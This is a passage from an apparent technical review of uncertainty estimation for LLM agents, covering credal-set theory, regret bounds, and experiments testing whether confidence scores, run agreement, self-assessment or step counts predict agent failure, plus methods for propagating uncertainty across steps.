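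Booking is worth 8 in the worst case and declining only 4, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling does not change this order. Booking the 19th looks bad if the initial probability of the 12th was 0.9, but in that case the plan already does well because of what it earns after the other answer. The method requires the agent to remember what it would have done and earned after answers it never received. If the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

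### Regret bounds and working agents

The main proofs concern agents that repeat a task T times and learn from the results. An agent's regret is T times the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first bounds on this regret for repeated choices between actions whose outcomes follow unknown credal sets.

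In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) improved the bounds and extended them to tasks with several steps, where the agent chooses a policy for the whole run. In the two cases they study, total regret over T runs grows roughly as √T, so regret per run shrinks towards zero.

They measure regret against the worst-case value because matching the best action in hindsight can take exponentially many attempts in such environments. This standard is low, but the agent need not do badly in a favorable environment. If several hypotheses are true, its average reward eventually matches or exceeds the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

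The bounds are far from practical use. Suppose a task has H steps, S possible situations and A actions, and the most an agent can earn in a whole run is about 1. Total regret after T runs is then at most about √(H²S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 steps, 100 situations and 10 actions, this guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 400 billion runs. Agents may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

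Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm with regret of about √T for the special case in which actions and outcomes are points in balls and linear equations connect them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their earlier bound of T^(2/3) to √T. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, makes the problem NP-hard, so it probably has no fast algorithm.

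Infra-Bayesianism still needs at least one true hypothesis, although a partial one is enough. In the expired passport example, a hypothesis that puts no limit on the share of useless tickets allows every ticket to be useless, so the agent never books. A hypothesis that at most 5% are useless lets the agent book in some cases, but it could be false. The agent no longer has to list every cause of failure, but it needs a reliable limit on the harm from unlisted causes.

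The agent that Aryal and colleagues built is a proof of concept for problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. They leave decisions over several steps to future work, so their tests do not show that the new update can keep a long plan from failing.

### Credal sets in language models

Work on language models has mostly used credal sets for single answers. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, trained five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, on top of one fixed model. Each adapter gives a probability for an answer, and the lowest and highest of the five are the answer's lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

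They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. On questions about a passage of text, it committed 31–48% of the time when given the right passage and 4–8% of the time when given a wrong one.

Much of this benefit comes from having five adapters. On the passage questions, the lower probability predicted errors by Gemma, one of the models, with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.806 for the entropy of the adapters' averaged forecast. On one multiple-choice test, the averaged forecast did slightly better, with 0.944 against 0.942. The credal set most clearly adds a rule for when to answer that needs no tuned threshold.

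Like semantic entropy, the method misses any mistake that all its forecasts share. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters cover too few of the plausible ways to train the model.

They also cite a 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues ask language models to state lower and upper probabilities directly. A literature search found no study that tests credal sets over an agent's whole run. Such a test would have to follow the set through tool calls and memory, and compare the agent's results with those of an agent that uses a single well-chosen probability.

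## Experiments on whether confidence measures predict an agent's failure

Most tests of uncertainty on whole runs use simpler measures than credal sets. Researchers give an agent tasks that a program can grade, compute a confidence score for each run, and check whether successful runs got higher scores than failed ones. The scores come from methods developed for single answers: token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence.

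Several of these tests use τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline (50 tasks), a retailer (114) and a telecom company (114). A second language model plays the customer. The agent must follow the company's rules, talk to the customer and use tools that read or change a database. An airline run fails if it leaves the database in the wrong state, so an agent that books a flight on the wrong date fails even if the conversation went well.

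### Token probabilities over a whole run

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, once on each retail and telecom task. They averaged three scores over each run: the log-probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy of its token probabilities, and its stated confidence in each action. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Token likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
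|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these figures are close to what guessing would give. The last row is unreliable because Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks. The scores correlated significantly with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Average uncertainty during the runs also did not separate failed runs from successful ones, and on telecom it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs.

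Oh and colleagues conclude that agents need a new framework, but they tested only part of their own formula. The formula adds up the uncertainty in the request, the actions and the observations, while the scores they tested averaged the uncertainty in the actions alone. An average over steps doesn't determine a run's chance of success.

They examined the observations separately. Because a language model played the customer, they could compare the actual probabilities of its messages with those the agent's model assigned. These differed considerably. A separate model, instructed to predict the conversation as an impartial observer, came closer to the actual probabilities in many cases. Estimating the missing term is therefore hard, but may be possible.

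In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran a larger comparison with five models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on all three τ²-bench domains and 200 tool-use tasks from the BFCL-v4 benchmark. Token probabilities did best on BFCL-v4, where some scores reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three models.

Elsewhere, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined confidence across steps and on the task domain. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73, but the probability of its first action alone had an AUROC of 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-adjusted probability at any step had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks.

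A score with an AUROC of 0.24 contains information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.76, but an operator would have to know in advance which tasks require the reversal. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set in the main comparison, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, although only 21 were clearly below it once the researchers allowed for chance.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports similar reversals on τ²-bench. The probability of the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on retail tasks. Random scores in the same test had AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.47 instead of 0.5, which gives an idea of how much chance affects results on so few tasks.

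The reversals may occur because an agent can word a useful question to the customer in many ways, while a premature tool call has a fixed format. The wording it chooses for the question then gets a lower probability than the tool call, even though asking is the better action.

### Agreement among repeated runs

Oh and colleagues thought that resampling long runs would take too many resources. Bouchard and Chauhan tried it with three extra runs per task, which is practical in a simulator. They measured agreement between runs in several ways. A simple measure divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. In a more elaborate one, another model reads both transcripts and judges whether they led to the same outcome, without seeing the correct outcome.

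| Method | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Agent's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement in outcomes, as judged by a model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages use the best version of each method for each model and task set, chosen after the results were known, which favours methods with many versions. Token probabilities had at least twelve versions but averaged only 0.628, while the comparison of outcomes had one. So some single-answer methods work reasonably well on runs, better than the results for averaged token probabilities suggested.

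Counting the agent's turns, however, predicts failure almost as well as agreement in outcomes, because successful runs tend to be shorter. Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, Bouchard and Chauhan's figures average 0.66 for the turn count and 0.68 for agreement in outcomes. They did not test whether agreement adds anything to the turn count.

Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most current methods for measuring uncertainty group a model's outputs by similarity, and so measure whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right. A model that repeats the same wrong answer will look certain, which is the weakness already noted in semantic entropy. They add that the results are sensitive to the methods' settings, and that researchers often evaluate uncertainty against unstable substitutes for the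 truth.

The objection does apply to some agents. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so when two of its runs agreed, both had usually failed. Agreement in outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34 on these tasks.

Consistency can still be evidence of correctness. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where one succeeded and the other failed. If the original run was the successful one in half of these mixed pairs, a second run matches a successful original about 73% of the time and a failed original about 36% of the time. One match therefore roughly doubles the odds that the original run succeeded.

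A Bayesian would treat agreement as evidence whose strength depends on the agent and the task. For GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, agreement would lower the estimated odds of success. Chen and colleagues describe the mistake of reading the degree of agreement directly as a probability of being right. Correcting this mistake requires records of how often agreeing runs succeed, but it doesn't require a new theory.

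Repeating a run is often impossible outside a simulator. For example, running a booking task four times could result in four tickets being bought. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore also tried resampling only the agent's next action at each point, without carrying it out. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on the 50 airline tasks, the best version of this method had an AUROC of only 0.59. Much of the useful signal seems to come from the results of the different actions.

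### Asking the agent before, during and after a task

Asking the agent's model whether the run succeeded takes much less compute. Bouchard and Chauhan gave each model the transcript up to its last action, together with the company's rules, and measured the probability the model gave to the answer "true". This probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Being good at the task didn't guarantee good self-assessment. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of airline tasks, but the AUROC was 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

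Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how a model's estimate of its chance of success depends on when the estimate is made. Three leading models of early 2026 attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. For each model, a separate copy estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution. In a variant of the later review, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

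The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Success rate | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the estimates were much too high, and their Brier scores were all worse than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would get. Agreement between models was not a good sign of accuracy either. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

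For all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. The evidence that timing matters is weak, however. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals for the AUROC largely overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If timing made no difference, all three comparisons would favour the earlier estimate about one time in eight, even if the models' results were independent.

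Looking for bugs sometimes uncovered real problems. In one task, a program had to include an extra identifier in its search results, and the proposed solution failed. The ordinary reviewer saw that the solution added the identifier to a list of fields and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output.

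For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, looking for bugs mostly lowered all the estimates by similar amounts, 11 percentage points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones. Adjusting the estimates from ordinary reviews with a fitted curve gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, which suggests that looking for bugs helped the reviewers tell them apart, but the samples were too small to be sure.

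Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its true success rate. The other models also became less confident, but confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop was a poor guide to which runs to stop.

In other kinds of work, the end of the run may be more informative. *Last Step Matters* (2026) covers five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on long research tasks in which an agent searches for information and then gives an answer. Every confidence measure remained weak until 80–90% of the way through the run, then improved sharply at completion. The measures can therefore help an operator decide whether to trust the answer, but they improve too late to avoid most of the computation in a failed search.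 An operator also can't tell when a run is 80% complete, because its length is unknown until it ends.

### Confidence at every step

Lin and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting steps from the start. At each step, they asked the agent how confident it was in the current action and how likely the whole run was to succeed. They compared its estimate for the whole run with the prediction of a simple model that used only the step number.

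Their longest runs were in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a run could last up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. The results below pool the estimates from all steps.

| Agent and estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
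| Llama-3.1-8B, stated chance of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The step number predicted failure better than the agent's own estimate on every measure. It works well here because successful runs end early, while failing ones continue to the limit. For Qwen3.5-9B, runs on the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and 97% succeeded, while runs on the hardest took 46 steps and 14% succeeded. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing, so an operator who relied on them would have stopped the wrong runs.

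The step number is less useful when all runs have similar lengths. Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, where two thirds of the runs took three steps. The agent's estimate ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) but was less well calibrated. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

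In a repeat of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step number had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The agent's stated confidence ranked runs better but was still far too high. Stated confidence can therefore add information, but whether it predicts failure better than the step number depends on the agent and the task.

Pooling the steps also hid how the error changed during a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Correcting all the estimates with one fitted curve reduced the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late estimates about as overconfident as before. In ALFWorld, the estimates over the last ten possible steps were 42 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama-3.1-8B.

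An agent could produce this pattern without becoming more confident. As successful runs finish, the remaining ones are increasingly likely to fail, so an agent that keeps reporting the same chance of success will become overconfident. To stay calibrated, it would have to lower its estimate as the run continues, even if nothing visibly goes wrong.

The two ALFWorld agents were also underconfident about individual actions but far too confident about the run, so an operator can't correct both with the same adjustment. In the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was 31 points too low, if an action counts as correct when it takes the agent no further from the goal. Yet both agents' average confidence in the first action that did take them further away was above 0.84.

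Recalibration can reduce calibration error without making the estimates useful for predicting failure. After Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's estimates with a fitted curve, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. The curve had changed nearly every estimate to 11%, the average success rate across all the recorded steps. Like the constant forecast in the single-answer case, the adjusted estimates were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which runs to stop.

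### Poor estimates and the theory behind them

Sequential Bayesian decision theory requires the probability of success given everything the agent has seen. None of these tests calculated that probability. They used token probabilities, agreement or the agent's reported confidence instead, so where these substitutes predicted failure poorly, the results are evidence against the substitutes rather than the theory.

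Two of the results suggest that the agents depart from the theory. An ideal Bayesian forecaster can't rank runs worse, on average, after receiving more information, because it can ignore whatever is irrelevant. If reviewers really do predict success less well after seeing the solution, they are using the extra information badly. An agent can also count its own steps from the record, so when its estimate predicts less well than the step number, it is failing to use evidence it already has.

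Training can recover some of the information about the outcome that is in a run's record but not reflected in an untrained agent's confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers trained agents to estimate at each step whether the whole run would succeed, using the final outcomes as labels. After this training, a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome across several environments. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained also predicted failure well.

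On Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, fitting a curve to 25 labelled runs improved the calibration of the agent's confidence estimates in about three quarters of the trials, and 200 runs were nearly always enough. But more labels did not make the estimates better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. That requires better inputs or a different model of the run, and Lin and colleagues left such trained models out of their comparison.

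All these experiments score a measure by whether it predicts the final result, so even a perfect ranking would not show whether agents need more categories of uncertainty. A flight-booking agent could correctly report a 60% chance of success without indicating whether the doubt concerns the user's date, the airline's prices or its own reasoning. Oh and colleagues similarly object that predicting failure alone discards information an agent could act on.

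The results may also change with stronger models. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and much of the evidence on long runs comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) leaves out τ²-bench's telecom tasks because current agents already solve nearly all of them.

Higher success rates can make an agent look better calibrated without improving its judgement. An agent that always reports a 77% chance of success is badly overconfident if it succeeds 22% of the time, but perfectly calibrated on easier tasks where it succeeds 77% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Stronger models also don't always report more accurate probabilities. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 66%, but Gemini's calibration error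 was about twice as large.

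## Experiments on how errors and doubts pass from step to step

A run's chance of success depends on whether failed steps tend to occur in the same runs or in different ones. Confidence estimates for individual steps don't show this, but researchers can measure it in tasks where they know which steps succeeded.

### How strongly steps depend on each other

Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or general-knowledge trivia. The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones, which gave four conditions of 150 chains each. In three conditions, errors within a chain were almost uncorrelated. In the fourth, mathematics in one conversation, the correlation was 0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.159. One such result in four tests is weak evidence that errors are correlated. No question built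 on an earlier answer, so the design also left little room for one error to lead to another.

When the model's confidences in single steps were multiplied together, dependence between the steps caused less error than overconfidence in them. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the condition with positive correlation, Lin and colleagues attribute an error of about 0.47 to overconfidence and about 0.05 to dependence.

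In ALFWorld, the simulated household, steps do build on each other. For example, an agent that leaves a mug in the wrong room has to go back for it. Two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, played each of 134 games three or four times on average. Lin and colleagues compared runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not be mistaken for dependence between steps. They measured how success at a step correlated with success at all earlier steps, using three definitions of success.

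| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the agent no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The simulator accepts the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Under the two stricter definitions of success, the correlation is clearly positive for both models. Under the lenient one, it is barely distinguishable from zero for Qwen and indistinguishable from it for Llama. About 96% of Llama's steps count as successes by that definition, so there is little variation to correlate.

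Weak dependence can still add up over a run. Under the lenient definition, multiplying the success rates of Qwen's steps predicts that 49% of runs will get through 20 steps without a failure, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction is 14% and the actual figure is 27%. Part of the gap probably arises because some games are easier than others.

Even within one game, these correlations don't prove that one mistake causes the next. One run may go better than another from start to finish because the agent happened to open the right cupboard first.

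### After the first mistake

Qwen moved away from its goal at least once in 201 of 512 runs, and Llama in 258 of 416. The first such move came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with such a move succeeded, and 8% of Llama's, compared with an implied 78% and 71% of their runs without one.

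Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the 50-step limit, because an agent that has undone its mistake may have too few steps left to finish. Difficult games probably explain some of the difference too, since they lead to more mistakes and more failures. In either case, an agent that has repaired the damage has fewer steps left than before the mistake, so its estimate of success has to reflect the number of steps remaining as well as the state of the household.

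### Mistakes that stay in view

An agent's mistakes could also cause new ones just by remaining in the text it reads. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at a later turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right numbers to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

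The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Accuracy also fell in long conversations with error-free histories, but it fell further when errors were planted. Larger models had the same problem, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. It resembles the mistake in the two-box game, except that the model seems to infer from its record how careful the writer is.

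Models that reasoned at length before each answer were largely immune to self-conditioning. Most leading agents now reason this way, so self-conditioning on simple calculations may matter less for them. The experiment doesn't show whether such models are also immune to a wrong assumption that looks like an established fact, such as a note that the user flies on the 12th.

### What a handoff hides

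When the flight agent calls the airline's booking tool, the date field contains "12 June" whether the agent gave that date a probability of 0.95 or 0.51. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that such a *handoff*, in which one step or component passes a result to the next, makes an uncertain decision look reliable. A complete tool call appears ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it.

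In their formal argument, an agent considers three search queries and sends the most probable one. It sends the same query whether the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so any estimate that uses only the query must be the same in both cases. A later component may detect that a query is badly worded, but it cannot detect that the choice was nearly a tie.

This holds for a component that receives only the result. A component that can also read the user's message may detect, without being told, that "next Friday" is ambiguous. A single agent that keeps the whole conversation in its context therefore loses less information at a handoff than a system that sends each component only a date.

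Shi and colleagues tested how much doubt different handoffs preserve. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered HotpotQA questions using a web search. They labelled a question "uncertain" if the semantic entropy of 20 sampled answers was high. A second component then tried to predict the label from what Qwen-1.5B passed on.

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70% |
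| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89% |

The internal state is a list of numbers that the model computes while it writes its answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that it preserves doubts that scores and words leave out. However, the accuracies should be compared with a baseline. Under their strict threshold, 79% of 600 questions were uncertain. If the test had the same mix, a component that always predicted "uncertain" would be as accurate as one that read the description.

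The experiment also doesn't show that a single number is too little information to pass on. The label comes from a single number, the semantic entropy, so passing on that number would have given a perfect AUROC. The score in the test did badly because it estimated the entropy poorly. A better case for richer handoffs is that the next component can't learn from a single number what the doubt is about.

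Shi and colleagues also compared later components with and without an uncertainty signal, and the signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested. Reducing overconfidence is closer to what an operator cares about than predicting a label, although a component can also become less overconfident by lowering its confidence in everything.

### When a number changes its meaning

A confidence score can mislead even when it is passed unchanged from one step to the next. Suppose the airline's search tool attaches 0.95 to a list of flights, meaning that the prices are probably current. The booking step would misinterpret the score if it took it as a 95% chance that the user will be satisfied.

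Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, call this *object drift*. They propose recording five facts with every uncertainty signal: what it is about, what kind of decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. The kind of decision matters because a score good enough for choosing which runs to inspect may not be good enough for stopping one automatically.

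Their taxonomy sorts methods by where someone or something uses the signal. It may stay inside a single request to a model, pass between parts of the system, or reach people and organisations outside. Within the system, they distinguish four mechanisms:

- Uncertainty carries over from one step to the next.
- It determines the next action, such as asking for help or switching to a stronger model.
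- It changes form when it passes to another component or agent.
- It persists after the run and changes how later runs proceed.

Xia and colleagues find that research has concentrated on what happens inside a single request, with less work on the system and the least on people and organisations. They also point out that ranges and sets of probabilities preserve distinctions that a single number loses, but fewer components can read them.

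### Adding up doubt over a run

Several methods carry uncertainty from step to step by combining the steps' uncertainty scores. SAUP, from 2025, gives a step more weight if the agent's reasoning has drifted from the task or does not fit the latest observation. For example, if three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, their plain average is 0.27. If the middle step gets three times the weight because it doesn't fit the latest observation, a simple weighted average is 0.40.

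TRACER (2026) is designed for runs where one bad episode is hidden among many good steps. It combines how improbable the agent's words are with signs of repetition and incoherence, and gives more weight to the worst part of the run. Suppose 19 steps have a risk score of 0.1 and one has a score of 0.9. The average over all 20 steps is 0.14, but the average of the worst two is 0.5.

UProp (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps. Suppose the flight agent reads "next Friday" as the 12th in 70% of sampled runs and as the 19th in the rest, and always books the hotel for the same date as the flight. Once the agent has chosen the flight, the hotel date is certain, so the uncertainty measured at the hotel step alone is zero. Across the sampled runs, however, the hotel date has 0.88 bits of entropy, all of it from the flight date.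 This is the mutual information between the two choices. Adding 0.88 bits for the flight to 0.88 for the hotel would count the same uncertainty twice.

Estimating the inherited part requires sampling alternative runs, which takes a lot of compute and is often impossible outside a simulator. All three methods also only estimate risk. They can show that the hotel booking depends on a doubtful date, but not how a new message from the user should change that date.

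### Keeping the reasons in memory

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a method, AUQ, that uses an agent's doubt to change what it does. After each step, the agent stores its action, the observation, a stated confidence and a written explanation. The flight agent might write, "Book the 12th. Confidence 0.6. The user may mean the following week." The agent can read this note at later steps, so it is less likely to treat the date as settled.

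If the confidence falls below a threshold, often about 0.9, the agent doesn't carry out the action. Instead, it generates three new proposals, each with its own confidence, that must address the stored explanation. An action's score is the sum of the confidences of the proposals for it, divided by three. If two proposals are to ask the user, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one is to book, with a confidence of 0.95, asking scores 0.57 and booking scores 0.32.

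If the best score is still below the threshold, the agent tries again with the full history of the run instead of only the recent part it normally keeps. With a threshold of 0.9, this happens whenever the three proposals do not all match, because two matching proposals can score at most 0.67. The agent saves the final action in memory with its new confidence.

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce tested the parts separately in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates.

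| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| With notes on its doubts | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| With repeated sampling and a vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| With reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| With notes and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Keeping the notes raised success by only about two percentage points. Reflection raised it much more, but repeated sampling alone achieved over half of the full method's gain. The notes helped calibration more than success, reducing the calibration error of the agent's final confidence in ALFWorld from 0.31 to 0.11.

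Compared with the basic agent, the full method rescued 14.3% of the ALFWorld tasks and spoiled 3.6%, for a net gain of 10.7 points. It rescued about 39% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled about 6% of those that would have succeeded. The interventions that Vasudev and colleagues piloted in ALFWorld spoiled a larger share than they rescued. The two teams used different agents, but the contrast suggests that the damage from interrupting an agent depends heavily on how one interrupts it. AUQ revises an action before the agent takes it and shows the agent what the doubt is about.

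Reflection can also turn doubt into false confidence. It tended to raise the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs often started with high confidence, so their confidence had less room to rise, but in some failed runs the agent argued itself into a wrong plan. Storing the higher confidence in memory would then pass the mistake to later steps as if the agent had resolved its doubt.

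### Passing on the alternatives

A note in words takes space in the agent's memory, and a single confidence doesn't name the other possibilities. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have the agent pass on a list of possible answers. Each answer comes with a probability and a summary of the model's internal state for that answer, usually 64 numbers. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

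w̃ᵢ = (1 − α) bᵢ + α pᵢ

wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ × exp(ρᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability of answer i, and pᵢ is its probability based on the new public evidence without the inherited information. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new evidence gets. The adjustment ρᵢ raises or lowers each answer's probability separately, using its stored internal state and the new evidence. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

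Suppose the flight agent inherits probabilities of 0.7 for the 12th and 0.3 for the 19th. It then finds an email that would give 0.2 and 0.8 on its own. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.45 and 0.55. If the network also doubles the weight of the 19th, the final probabilities are 0.29 and 0.71.

On yes-or-no questions, LProp sets α to zero. The formula then has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(ρᵢ) in place of the probability of the new evidence if answer i is true. The network learns this factor from examples instead of deriving it from a model of the world, but the update still doesn't need a different theory of probability.

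In one recorded case, the model first gave a probability of 0.92 to a wrong answer to a statistics question and 0.05 to the right one. It raised the right answer to 0.77 after reading a worked solution, and to 0.87 after a check of that solution. Its doubt about whichever answer it preferred therefore rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when it switched answers, then fell to 0.13. An agent that simply kept its first confidence would have remained confident in the wrong answer.

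Shi and colleagues compared LProp with the other four methods on four sets of questions, using Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. They turned each question into a short run by releasing the evidence in stages. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sender read the first third of the passage and the receiver read the rest in two parts. The receiver's only information about the first third was what LProp passed on.

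LProp gave the best answers and the best ranking of right and wrong answers in all eight combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.81, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for AUQ, 0.51 to 0.65 for SAUP, 0.46 to 0.65 for UProp and 0.48 to 0.54 for TRACER. LProp also processed 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average and 71% fewer than UProp, because it did not write reflections or sample further runs.

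The comparison favours LProp in some ways. Its network was trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each test, while AUQ needs no training. SAUP, TRACER and UProp do not revise answers, so the researchers added one round of reflection to each. The converted questions involve no purchases or other actions that change the world, and evidence arrives on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does.

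Another test with Qwen3-8B varied what the sender passed to the receiver. The table shows the number of correct answers before and after the receiver read the new evidence.

| Test | Before | Probabilities only | Summary in words | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (1,000 questions) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
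| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Probabilities alone helped much less than the full method, and on HotpotQA they didn't help at all. But a summary in ordinary words, at most 128 tokens long, achieved most of the full method's gain on three of the four tests and half the gain on HotpotQA. LProp requires access to a model's internal states, so the summary is useful to developers who don't have that access.

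The summary describes evidence that the receiver has not read, and the internal state probably contains some of the same information. The extra correct answers could therefore come from passing on more evidence rather than more doubt. Separating the two would require letting the receiver read everything and then testing whether knowing the sender's doubts still helps.

LProp also cannot add an answer to its list. On HotpotQA, it reserves some probability for "other" but must choose one of the answers the sender proposed. If the flight agent lists only the 12th and the 19th, no later evidence can lead it to book the 26th. This is the same problem as the expired passport, and a better rule for updating the listed possibilities does not solve it.

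### Agreement among several agents

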